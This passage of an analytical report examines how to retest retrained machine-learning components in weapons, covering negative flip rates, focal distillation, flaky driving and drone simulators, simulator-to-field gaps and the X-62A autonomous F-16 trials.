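In the middle column the figure never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes, because "no worse than the old one" includes "exactly as good", and the assessor has claimed nothing better than 0.001 for the old one. Littlewood and colleagues accept that this is too cautious to be useful, and the last column shows one solution. An assessor might well believe that a short hand-written interlock is faultless, but no one could believe this of a classifier already known to get 50 pictures in 1,000 wrong.

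It is also unclear how sure anyone can be that a retrained model is no worse. For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50 percent as a cautious figure, because programmers succeed more often than they fail. Putting 50 percent into their formula gives about 0.0013 after 1,000 passes, not much above the 0.00104 in the table. The exact confidence therefore matters less after many fresh tests. It matters more that the claim concerns the dangerous failure, such as misreading an ambulance, and not overall accuracy.

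Littlewood and colleagues show that assessors are too optimistic if they use all their beliefs about the old system's reliability as the starting point for the new one, even when the new system is certain to be at least as good. The new system might be only just reliable enough to pass the tests, and those beliefs give that possibility too little weight.

Doubt about the new version can also increase the number of tests needed. In one of their examples, an assessor has a detailed picture of the old system's reliability and is 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. The assessor then needs 100,000 passed tests to support a failure probability of 0.000114. The ordinary calculation, which ignores the old system, requires about 40,000 at 99 percent confidence. The two methods measure slightly different things, but the example shows that using the old system's record doesn't always reduce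 the number of tests.

Salako and colleagues give an example in which a self-driving car moves from one city to another, and extra miles driven in the old city can weaken the case that it is safe in the new one. The developer wants to show with 95 percent confidence that the car causes fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, that takes 300 million miles without a fatal event. If the developer already has good reason to be 90 percent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than required, 75.5 million miles are enough. Experience in the old city can reduce the miles needed in the new one, but in one version of the example this benefit peaks at about 460 million miles in the old city and then declines.

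This is because the developer's assumptions don't rule out a car that performs very well in the old city and poorly in the new one. As the old record gets closer to perfect, a worst-case calculation has to give that combination more weight. The same mathematics applies when the software changes and the city stays the same. A weapon programme therefore can't make up for limited testing of a retrained model with a longer record for its predecessor.

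### Tuning to a familiar suite

Even a random sample loses some of its value when developers see it repeatedly. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true failure probability of 0.3 percent. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a random sample. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The team would naturally install that version, and the 3/n rule would wrongly give 95 percent confidence that its failure probability is below 0.3 percent, because that confidence level applies to a version chosen before the test.

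Developers can also tune to the test suite more directly by training on its images. If the model gets 30 ambulance images wrong in a nightly run, the quickest way to make the next run pass is to add those images to the training data.

The best evidence that the worry about reusing tests is exaggerated comes from image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two of them, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point gained on the old tests corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new ones. If tuning to the old tests had caused the drop, the latest models should have lost most of their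 advantage. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder and that years of reuse had done little harm.

This is reassuring about comparisons between models, but less so for a weapon. The benchmarks had 10,000 test pictures or more, and researchers weren't supposed to train on them. A suite with 300 pictures of ambulances would be much easier to fit by accident. The drop in accuracy is also worrying. Careful researchers tried to reproduce a test set, and the same models did more than ten points worse on the new one. A weapon programme should not expect its pictures to match a battlefield more closely than the new test set matched the original. Withholding a test set from the developers, as the Pentagon's test manual requires, keeps them from tuning the software to it but doesn't make the pictures more like the battlefield.

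### An enemy who changes the conditions

Conditions can differ from the test data by chance, as with weather, or because an enemy changes them on purpose. In the smoke example, the classifier failed on 0.29 percent of encounters because only a tenth of them involved smoke. If the enemy notices the weakness and puts smoke around 80 percent of the vehicles, the failure rate rises to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.62 percent, even though the software hasn't changed and still passes every regression test. This is higher than the 1.05 percent expected from the deliberately hard test set, so that figure is no longer a safe upper bound.

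The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter about the US Air Force, states that models in service will certainly meet conditions that were absent from their training data. Developers therefore need to collect data on the new conditions, retrain the model and test it on both old and new conditions. The National Academies judged that the Air Force was not ready to do this continuously. Doing so would also require data links that may not work in a war, when conditions change fastest.

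Enemies exploit hand-written rules too. If a ship's gun fires only on tracks that close faster than 200 metres per second, an enemy who learns this will attack at 190. But engineers know about the threshold and can test on both sides of it. A neural network has no list of thresholds to test, although an enemy who captures a copy can search automatically for pictures that fool it. Testers should run the same search first, but if they find nothing, they can't calculate a failure probability from that result, because the search doesn't sample inputs at random.

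Testers can protect themselves against some changes by setting a separate limit on the failure rate for each condition. Suppose they list ten conditions and want 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent in all of them. They would need to run about 5,300 random trials in each condition, or 53,000 in total, without a failure. An enemy could then mix the ten conditions in any proportion without pushing the overall failure rate above 0.1 percent. The limits still assume that encounters within each condition resemble the random trials, and they don't cover new conditions, such as trucks that an enemy has painted in an untested pattern.

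## Experiments on updated models

Several research groups have trained a model, replaced it with a new version and counted the answers that changed. Their usual measure is the negative flip rate, the share of all test inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

### A better model with 300 new errors

Suppose a programme tests a vehicle classifier on 10,000 images. The old model gets 9,200 right and the retrained one gets 9,400 right, but 300 images that used to be right are now wrong. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) sorts test inputs into four groups, which for this update look like this:

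| | New model right | New model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 8,900 | 300 (negative flips) |
| Old model wrong | 500 (positive flips) | 300 |

The negative flip rate is 300 / 10,000, or 3 percent. Accuracy rose from 92 to 94 percent because the 500 corrections outnumbered the 300 new errors. An update with 200 corrections and no new errors would have produced the same two percentages, so nobody can distinguish the two updates by average accuracy alone.

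The difference matters a great deal if the 300 include protected objects. If 200 of the images show ambulances, the old model might have recognised 190 of them. Suppose 60 of the negative flips are ambulances that the new model classifies as military trucks, and it corrects none of the ten old errors. Accuracy on ambulances then falls from 95 to 65 percent, and the number misclassified rises from 10 to 70. Ambulances make up only 2 percent of the images, though, so the new model would still pass a rule that overall accuracy must not fall. According to *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems*, evaluation of neural networks still concentrates on such overall figures.

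### Flips without any change in the data

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) takes up an idea from earlier work that people who rely on an AI adviser learn when to trust it, so an update that makes new mistakes can mislead them even if it is more accurate than the previous version. A pilot who has seen target-marking software handle ambulances correctly for a year will probably stop checking them.

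Srivastava and colleagues used two scores. The first is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model keeps, which in the example is 8,900 / 9,200, or 97 percent. The second is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, which is 300 / 600, or 50 percent. The second score is useful for very accurate models because if a model makes only ten errors in 10,000, the first score will be close to 100 percent even if all ten are new.

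The researchers began with a minimal update, training a simple credit-risk model twice on the same 6,000 records with different random seeds. Over 25 such pairs, the second model got wrong an average of 5.5 percent of the cases the first had got right, and about 22 percent of its errors were new. Many of the flips were on cases where the models had low confidence, but some were on cases where one of them had been very confident. As the researchers compared more pairs, the number of test cases that had flipped at least once rose to about 800 of 1,973, then levelled off. A tester who watched only the cases that flipped last time would therefore miss many of the next flips.

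Bad labels can do much more damage. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues trained a character recogniser on a small clean dataset, then retrained it on one five times as large. In the larger dataset, they had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the examples of a few similar characters, such as the letter "o" and the digit "0". Overall accuracy rose by about 14 percentage points, while accuracy on the digit "0" fell from 89 to 10 percent. There were 62 characters, so if each had the same number of test images, this drop lowered overall accuracy by less than 1.3 points. Accuracy on the capital "Z" also fell, from 79 to 21 percent, although its labels had not been altered. Similarly, if an analyst labelling drone footage confuses two kinds of truck, the retrained model could become worse at recognising a third kind.

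Reporting accuracy for each class would have exposed the problem with the zeros, but it can miss a drop in accuracy on other groups of inputs. Srivastava and colleagues trained a language model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and reversed some of the labels on comedies. With between 40 and 47 percent of these labels reversed, accuracy improved for both positive and negative reviews but fell for comedies. Similarly, a new classifier could do better on ambulances in general and worse on ambulances seen from behind. The list of flips helps because nobody has to guess the affected group in advance. With 47 percent of the comedy labels reversed, comedies made up about 60 percent of the flips, compared with 20 percent with clean labels.

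Srivastava and colleagues also give a reason not to reject every model with flips. A test set may contain cases that rarely occur in use, and if the stakes are low, it can be sensible to get a few of them wrong in return for higher accuracy. In a weapon, this argument is reasonable when the model confuses two types of tank, but not when it misidentifies an ambulance.

### Training a new model to keep the old right answers

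In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) gave the negative flip rate its usual definition and tried to reduce it. They first showed that two copies of the ResNet-152 network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points, both reached 78.3 percent accuracy but differed on 10.4 percent of the test images. If half of those differences were for the worse, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2 percent of images without improving accuracy.

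Their main method, focal distillation, adds a penalty during training whenever the new model's scores for an image differ from the old model's. In the best version the penalty is six times as heavy on images that the old model got right. The new model therefore learns to copy its predecessor mostly where the predecessor was correct. Results on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were as follows:

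| Update | Training | New model's error rate | Negative flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same small network, retrained | Ordinary | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| | Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Larger network | Ordinary | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| | Focal distillation | 26.53% | 2.92% |
| Larger network and more data | Ordinary | 23.81% | 3.56% |
| | Focal distillation | 27.90% | 2.44% |

The trade-off is favourable in the simplest case, where almost two thirds of the flips disappear and accuracy falls by 0.18 points. Accuracy falls much more in the last case, which is closer to a real update. Per 10,000 images, focal distillation prevents 112 new errors there but leaves the model with 409 more errors in total. A programme might accept that if most of the 112 involved protected objects such as ambulances, but the method does not distinguish among the images that the old model got right. Developers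 could put a heavier penalty on protected objects, though Yan and colleagues did not test this, and a heavier penalty does not always help. When they raised the penalty on previously correct images from six times to 21 times the basic level, the flip rate rose to 6.94 percent, which is worse than with ordinary training.

Ensembles did better. Yan and colleagues built both the old and new versions by averaging the outputs of 16 small networks, and got a flip rate of 1.70 percent with no loss of accuracy. But running 16 networks takes about 16 times the computing power of running one, which a missile may not have, and the old version has to be an ensemble too.

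Starting from shared weights isn't enough to prevent flips either. Yan and colleagues began both models from the same pretrained network and still measured a flip rate of 7.77 percent on a collection of wildlife photographs. They also could not pick out the flips by looking for uncertain answers. Uncertainty tended to be higher for images that flipped, but it was also high for many that did not.

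An update can also make a model worse in ways that ordinary test images do not reveal. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", in which a new model loses the old one's resistance to deliberate manipulation of a particular input. Both versions might recognise a clean picture of an ambulance, but only the old one recognises it after an enemy alters a few pixels. To find such cases, testers have to attack both versions and compare the results picture by picture.

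### When only the test software changes

All these comparisons assume that the test software stayed the same. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Huo, Wan and colleagues examined what happens when it changes. They used V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns from video to predict how a scene will develop. Each of their 506 tests is a pair of videos, one physically possible and one impossible. For example, a barrier stops a solid object in one video, and the object passes through it in the other. The model passes a test if its prediction errors are smaller on the possible video.

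Huo and colleagues ran every pair under four settings, which varied how many frames the model could use as context. Their protocol, TetraState, records how many of the four answers were right. Four is a consistent pass and zero a consistent failure, while three and one are a pass and a failure that depend on the setting. A two-two split is inconclusive and doesn't count towards accuracy. They then compared two revisions of the test software while leaving the model's weights alone:

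| Revision | Accuracy before and after | Tests whose outcome changed | Worse | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair of a scoring bug | 48.3% to 48.5% | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Deliberate change in how context is scored | 48.5% to 51.1% | 214 | 114 | 100 |

The bug had averaged meaningless zeros into the scores. It never caused a crash, and the researchers found it only by reading the code. Eight of the 11 changed tests went from right under every setting to wrong under every setting, or the reverse.

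In the second revision, accuracy rose from 48.5 percent (228 of 470 tests) to 51.1 percent (226 of 442), although the number of correct tests fell, because more tests became inconclusive and dropped out of the calculation. A tester who compared only the majority answer on each pair would have missed 43 of the 114 tests that got worse, because their majority answer stayed the same while the number of right answers fell.

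These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a good classifier. V-JEPA 2 scored near chance on these pairs, so many of its answers may have been close enough for any small change to flip them. Huo and colleagues also describe the two revisions as case studies that they analysed after the fact, on a single system. But the danger remains for a weapon programme, because engineers who update the classifier and the test software in the same week can't tell which update changed a result.

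The evidence for testing in several settings is slightly broader, because Huo and colleagues also tested a second model, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano, which scored 70.6 percent. Across the two models, 30 percent of the conclusive results depended on the setting, so a single run would often have been misleading.

### Finding the new errors with fewer checks

Running a new model on 100,000 images is cheap, but someone has to say what each image shows, which is the oracle problem again. Srinivasan and Raphael (2026), in *RiskBlend*, published in August, proposed a way to decide which inputs people should check first. Their method ranks inputs by four signals:

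- how close the input is to known negative flips in a labelled sample
- how far the predicted probability moved between versions
- whether the prediction crossed, or came near, the line between two classes
- how much the training examples most similar to the input changed

The method learns from the labelled sample how much weight to give each signal.

Srinivasan and Raphael scored each ranking by how early the flips appear in it. For example, if four flips are at positions 10, 20, 30 and 40 in a list of 1,000 inputs, their average position is 25 and the score is about 1 − 25/1,000, or 0.975. A random order scores about 0.5. They tried four datasets, five kinds of classifier and four kinds of update, and repeated each combination with 15 random seeds. RiskBlend had the best average score in all 80 combinations. Its averages for the four datasets ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, and its lead over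 the next best method ranged from 0.003 to 0.317.

However, the rival methods were fairly weak. None of them looked at the old version's predictions, even though a negative flip is always an input on which the two versions disagree. In the example with 10,000 images, the models disagree on between 800 and 1,100, depending on how often they are both wrong in different ways. Checking all of these disagreements, even in random order, would find all 300 flips and score about 0.95. Srinivasan and Raphael did not compare RiskBlend with this simple rule. Their results suggest that it would do well, because removing the signal about crossing between classes hurt RiskBlend the most.

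The experiments used only tables of data, such as bank and hospital records, and included no images or deep networks. For weapons, a ranking would be most useful for new, unlabelled drone footage. The images in a regression suite already have labels, so a computer can check them all.

### Replacing one learned module

Qin and colleagues experimented with robot-arm controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They trained four versions of each module, varying only the random seed. When each version of the reaching module controlled the whole peg task alone, the four succeeded in 88, 27, 5 and 3 percent of 100 trials. Averaged over every possible swap of the reaching module, the effect on the complete task was close to zero, because the gains from installing the best version cancelled the losses from removing it.

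Qin and colleagues tried a conventional code-based test selection tool, which reruns the tests that depend on changed files, but it did not help. It selected no tests when it compared source code, because all four versions came from identical training code, and it selected every test when it compared weight files.

They then tried a compromise in which testers first run the new module alone. If its success rate differs from the old module's by at least ten percentage points, they accept or reject it on that basis. Otherwise, they run the complete task. This method matched the reference verdict on 39 of 48 updates, compared with 36 for running the complete task every time, and took half as much testing. The three-update difference is small enough to be due to chance.

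The compromise did at least as well as running the complete task every time because of how Qin and colleagues defined a regression. For the reference verdict, they counted an update as a regression unless it improved the measured success rate, while the testers' rule tolerated a drop of up to five points. Of 24 regressions, running the complete task every time missed 12 and the compromise missed nine, all within the tolerated five points.

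The number of trials also changed how the methods ranked. With 30 trials per measurement, running the complete task every time agreed with the reference on 85 percent of updates, compared with 65 percent for testing the module alone, but this gap disappeared with 100 trials. Thirty trials measure success in steps of 3.3 points, so few drops fell within the tolerated range and the downside of tolerating them hardly showed. A weapon programme that tries out such a selection method on a few dozen simulated flights could easily misjudge it.

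### Engineers' experience and the military gap

Surveys suggest that engineers meet these problems outside the laboratory. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry*, collected 87 survey responses and interviewed seven senior practitioners. They identified entangled components and regressions in model performance as the two main problems in running tests. You, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems*, interviewed 22 developers from various fields about the difficulties of testing systems that keep changing, how they cope and what further support they want. Huo and colleagues cite the interviews as evidence that practitioners encounter regression faults, another name for negative flips. However, interviews can't show how often this happens, and they provide little evidence about weapon programmes.

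The tests also need upkeep. Platis and colleagues studied test maintenance in the car industry and identified 14 factors that affect it, five of them especially relevant to machine learning.

Public evidence from weapons is lacking. The experiments above used photographs, printed characters, film reviews, bank records, synthetic videos and simulated robot arms, and none updated a military target recogniser. Defence laboratories may well have run such experiments and kept the results secret, but without public results, outsiders can't tell whether a typical retrained target recogniser has a flip rate of 0.3 percent or 5 percent.

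None of the experiments measured flips in an object detector, although many weapons would need one. A classifier names the vehicle in a picture, while a detector also has to find it. An update can introduce new errors in a detector, such as missing an ambulance, drawing a box around only half of it, or reporting a tank in an empty field. A count of flips over labelled objects would leave out the false tank, because an empty field has no object to label. Testers would need to include empty scenes and count false alarms as errors.

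For a drone's flight policy, the natural unit of comparison is a starting situation, so a negative flip is a situation from which the old policy completes its task and the new one fails. Qin and colleagues compared versions from the same 100 starting positions, which is the right approach if the simulator is repeatable.

### A regression check for a learned component

The experiments support a procedure in which the programme stores the old model's answer to every case in the suite, runs the new model on the same cases and lists every change. People then examine the negative flips as well as counting them, because the flips may share something that nobody thought to track, as the comedies did.

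Testers should also compare the new version with an older reference version, not just the last release. Suppose a programme tolerates a drop of up to five percentage points per update, and a policy that starts at 90 percent loses four points in each of ten updates. Every update passes when compared with the previous release, but the policy ends at 50 percent.

Errors that could kill the wrong people need more weight than others. In the example with 10,000 images, suppose an ordinary error has a weight of 1 and a misclassified ambulance has a weight of 100. The old model made 800 errors, ten of them on ambulances, for a weighted total of 790 + 1,000 = 1,790. The new model made 600 errors, 70 of them on ambulances, for a weighted total of 530 + 7,000 = 7,530, which is more than four times as high despite the model's higher accuracy.

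Even when errors are weighted, 100 better guesses about tanks can offset a misclassified ambulance, so a separate limit for protected objects is safer, but it is hard to set. Suppose the limit is zero flips, and each of the 190 ambulances that the old model recognised has the same independent chance of flipping as any other image (300 in 9,200). A retrained model then has only about a 0.2 percent chance of passing. Cutting the flip rate by the same proportion as focal distillation did in its best case would raise this to about 10 percent. Retraining until a version passes would only tune the model to those 190 images. A limit above zero avoids this problem, but someone must then formally accept that the weapon no longer recognises some ambulances it used to recognise.

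Every case should run under several settings that the weapon will use, such as different frame rates, image compression levels and zoom. Developers should also repeat the training with several random seeds, on both the old and the new data. If retraining on the old data flips as many test results as retraining on the new data, the flips probably come from chance rather than the new pictures. The model that goes into the weapon must still pass the full check itself.

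With four settings and five training runs, each test has to be run 20 times. A suite of 10,000 images then needs 200,000 classifications, which takes 33 minutes at 100 per second. A suite of 1,000 one-minute flights would take two weeks on a single hardware rig, so most programmes would probably do the repeated runs on ordinary computers and save the rig for the chosen model.

The test software needs the same version control as the weapon. Huo and colleagues record the settings, source files and model versions behind every result, and their tools block attempts to combine results from different versions. When the test software has to change, testers can run the old model on both versions of it before they test the new model. Any differences in the old model's results must come from the test software.

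### Inputs outside the suite

A check like this finds every flip inside the suite. Its implications for other inputs depend on whether the testers picked the cases at random from real use. If they did, and 200 ambulance encounters produced no flips, the flip rate for such encounters would be below 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the 3/n rule.

Even a good estimate of the rate doesn't identify which encounters will go wrong. Testers can look for a pattern among the flips, but in the credit-risk experiment, flips kept appearing in new test cases until they had affected 40 percent of them.

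The comparison also omits the 300 images that both versions get wrong, including the ten ambulances that neither recognises. If the suite contains no ambulances in snow, both models could misclassify every ambulance in snow and the report on the update would not change.

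## Evidence from simulators and field trials

A regression suite for an image classifier can reuse the same pictures because the model's output does not change them. A test of a whole vehicle is harder to repeat because each turn the vehicle makes changes what its sensors pick up next. Engineers therefore store scenarios that fix the starting situation and the behaviour of everything except the vehicle, and rerun them after each change to the vehicle's software.

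### Replaying a scenario

Suppose an armed drone escorts a convoy past a village that commanders have marked as a no-fire zone. One stored scenario starts with the drone 80 metres up and 400 metres west of the village, in a steady north wind. An enemy truck appears after 10 seconds and drives into the village 20 seconds later. The run fails if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, the safe distance that *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) uses in its study of drone obstacle avoidance. It also fails if the drone releases a weapon predicted to land in the village or less than 200 metres outside it.

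Criteria like these avoid part of the oracle problem, since nobody has to decide which route the drone should take. They also produce a measurement as well as a pass or fail result. If the predicted impact point was 260 metres from the village with the old version and is 205 metres away with the new one, both runs meet the 200-metre minimum, but the margin has shrunk from 60 metres to 5 and testers should find out why.

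Recorded footage stays the same when the drone changes course, so the test needs a simulator that generates new images as the drone moves. Jiang and colleagues add that the recordings and simulation logs in a suite may change as the software does, so a programme has to track versions of its test data too.

The same scenario can run first on ordinary computers, then on the drone's own computer with simulated sensors, and finally on a test range. The range version might use a remote-controlled truck, an inert weapon and a boundary marked on empty ground to represent a village. A programme might run 3,000 scenarios overnight on ordinary computers, a few hundred on the drone's computer and ten on the range.

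Those ten will also leave out some of the most useful conditions. In *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (2023), a simulated drone passed its test in a 23 mph wind but failed in a 30 mph wind, which blew it into a lake. To repeat this on a range, testers would have to wait for the right wind and risk losing the drone.

A repair may work only in the scenario that exposed the fault, so storing that one case is not enough. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes how to turn a failure into a family of scenarios that share its cause. For the convoy drone, the family might vary the truck's speed and the wind. After an update, engineers rerun the whole family to see whether the fault persists, weakens or disappears. The method also checks that a failing variant fails for the original reason, since a gust alone could push the drone into the same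 wall.

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) argues that failures in situations close to recent real operation often matter more than failures in artificial edge cases. That is a good reason for engineers to build much of the test suite from logged missions, although an enemy may well look for the edge cases.

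### When the same test gives different verdicts

All this assumes that an unchanged vehicle gets the same verdict twice. Software engineers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with nothing changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common this is in two widely used driving simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. They generated 1,000 random scenarios for each of four set-ups and 100 for a slower one, ran every scenario ten times and counted those whose verdict changed:

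| Driving software | Staying in lane | Distance from other vehicles | Distance from fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA's conventional autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| Pylot: several neural networks and a conventional controller, in CARLA | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Transfuser: one neural network, in CARLA (100 scenarios) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG's own autopilot | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
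| BeamNG's own autopilot, alone on a single-lane road | 1% | – | – | – |

Learned components are not the main cause of the instability. CARLA's conventional autopilot was less stable than Pylot on all four requirements, and BeamNG's autopilot became almost perfectly stable once the researchers removed the traffic and the junction. But the design of the learned part seemed to matter. Amini and colleagues suggest that Transfuser's single network passes small differences between images directly to the steering, while Pylot's conventional controller can correct them.

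In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) compare three systems to separate the possible sources of variation that remained after they had fixed the random seeds they could control and run both simulators in their more repeatable mode. A lift dispatcher varied because its software searches for good assignments at random, even though its simulator was repeatable. A small rover varied mostly because of the equipment around it: the physics calculations, the order in which the computer handled events, and delays in messages between programs. A robot arm varied because its learned controller turns fresh random noise into movements each time.

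The remedy for inconsistent test results depends on what causes them. Testers can make the arm's controller repeatable by fixing the random numbers it uses, but a weapon that draws new ones in combat will behave in ways that nobody has tested. A single pass or fail is only one sample of such a weapon's behavior, so the result to report is its failure rate over many runs.

Discarding flaky tests, another remedy, would be a mistake for a weapon, although *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes it as one of the few remedies in use. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 unstable tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, when the streets vanished from under the car. In nine others, the car hit another vehicle on some runs and missed it on others. A regression suite should keep tests like these nine because they capture near misses.

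More realistic simulators can also be less repeatable. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3 percent of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA, which models vehicle physics and camera images in detail. None were flaky in MetaDrive, a simpler and faster simulator.

### How many repeats are enough

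Flaky tests produce false regressions. If 18 of a suite's 300 scenarios (6 percent) are unstable and fail half the time, and testers run each version once, four or five of the 18 will pass with the old version and fail with the new one by chance. About as many will appear to have improved. At BeamNG's rate of 74 percent, there would be about 55 false regressions, enough to make a real one hard to find.

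Single runs also miss failures. Pylot broke the rule on distance from other vehicles in 19 scenarios when each was run once, and in 66 when each was run ten times.

Amini and colleagues also checked how many runs it takes to reveal an unstable test. This time they counted a test as unstable if its measurements varied noticeably over ten runs, even if the verdict never changed. Depending on the set-up, two runs revealed between 37 and 71 percent of the unstable tests, four revealed 66 to 90 percent, and nine revealed at least 95 percent. A trained classifier given the scenario and the result of one run identified at least 76 percent, which could save a programme much simulator time.

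These percentages overstate how well repeated runs detect instability, because a scenario counted as unstable only if its result changed within ten runs. A scenario that fails on average once in 50 runs has an 82 percent chance of passing ten in a row, so it would usually have counted as stable. In a weapon, such a failure could be the most important one in the suite.

Comparing two versions takes even more runs. Suppose the convoy drone violated the no-fire zone in 5 percent of runs of one difficult scenario, and an update raises this to 15 percent. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, testers need about 140 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the 5 percent significance level. Even if they already had the old version's results, testing the new version on 300 such scenarios would occupy a single hardware rig for 29 days at one minute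 per run.

Valle and colleagues partly address this problem with a method that cuts a failing scenario down to the part that causes the failure, using repeated runs to check that the failure still occurs. They found that the shortened scenarios often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because fewer other events could interfere. A short scenario that fails in 90 percent of runs is a much better regression test than a long one that fails in 15 percent.

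### How much carries over to a real vehicle

A perfectly repeatable simulator can still be wrong, and simulators often disagree with one another. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a simple simulator and a detailed one. The verdicts matched in 78.5 percent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 percent for another.

Most of that agreement came from easy scenarios that the car passed in both simulators. They agreed on a failure in only 1.7 percent of cases, and the simple simulator reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures found in the detailed one. A programme that runs its nightly suite in a simple simulator could therefore have a high agreement rate and still miss most of the dangerous cases.

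Sorokin and colleagues dealt with this by training a classifier to predict where the two simulators would agree, and using the simple one only there. Their method found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time. This is a large gain for finding faults, but it helps less with clearing an update, because a test that passed in the simple simulator could still fail in the detailed one. When the researchers reran a sample of those passes in the detailed simulator, 20 percent of the emergency-braking tests and 16 percent of the highway tests failed.

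That study used no real car, so it measures only the gap between two simulations. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) followed up its simulated failures with outdoor tests. It studied Drone Response, search-and-rescue drone software with 28 named operating states. The researchers sent the software commands at awkward moments, such as during a change of state, and varied the wind, the GPS signal and the delay before each command.

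Researchers ran 11,160 simulated drone tests in 248 hours. They sorted the 77 failures into 11 kinds, three of which were false alarms caused by mistakes in the test oracle. The other eight were real faults, including one in which the drone did not respond to a person's attempt to take manual control during take-off. Over 18 months, the development team had found only one of the eight on its own, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

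The researchers then tried to reproduce six of the faults with a real six-rotor drone, leaving out one that depended on GPS conditions they couldn't control and one that might have caused a crash. Six faults are too few to measure how often simulated failures also occur on real drones. Even if all six recurred, the test would show with 95 percent confidence only that more than about 60 percent of such faults carry over. The faults also lay in how the software handled commands and changes of state, which a simulator can copy fairly well. Simulated and real behavior could differ more for a neural network that processes camera images, because it may react to light and texture that the simulator renders slightly wrong.

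Some failures also occur only in reality, and these are a greater concern for regression testers than failures that occur only in simulation. *HIFuzz* (2023), a study of how people and small drones interact, describes a take-off fault that affected the researchers' own system for months. It appeared in about one of every seven real take-offs but never in the simulator, so no number of simulated reruns would have exposed it. A tester flying the real drone would have needed 20 take-offs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, and a team that made one check flight after each update would have missed it six times out of seven.

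### Learned software in a real fighter

The best public evidence about updating learned software on a combat aircraft comes from the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that other software can fly it. Two research programmes used it in December 2022. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, worked on close-range dogfighting. Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), run by the Air Force Research Laboratory, covered navigation and simulated fights against an enemy beyond visual range.

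The laboratory counts 12 flights that month. The first opponents were simulated. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, and the two aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes.

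That averages almost 4,800 changed lines per flight, which is fast for a fighter, given that F-35 updates have taken years. But lines of code are a poor measure of change in a learned component, because retraining can alter it without changing any code. Kohler does not separate changes to the learned agents from changes to the ordinary software around them.

The team cleared changes in stages. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ACE teams had to progress from software simulation to hardware-in-the-loop simulation before a live flight. The school's research director, Chris Cotting, told Breaking Defense that the parked X-62A can also act as its own ground simulator (*Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI*). Engineers could switch agents in minutes, and the AACO team could update an agent with flight data and fly it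 again within hours.

They could move so fast because the safety of the aircraft did not depend on the agent. The learned software ran on computers separate from the F-16's own flight controls. If it exceeded limits that Cotting called a "safety sandbox", the aircraft automatically reverted to those controls. A specially trained pilot in the back seat could also switch the agent off at any time. Cotting said that early testing, before any agents flew, checked that the new equipment had not broken the original flight controls or this fallback.

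That was an ordinary regression test of conventional software. Once the fallback had passed, the school could change the agent without repeating the whole safety case, provided nobody changed the fallback or its limits. The flights are therefore good evidence that a programme can update learned software quickly when people and conventional systems can take over, but much weaker evidence that retesting the agent alone would have been enough.

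Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. This result does not necessarily hold for all 21 flights, and it leaves out any cases in which the automatic limits intervened first. After the first flights, ACE's manager said there had been no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without giving details.

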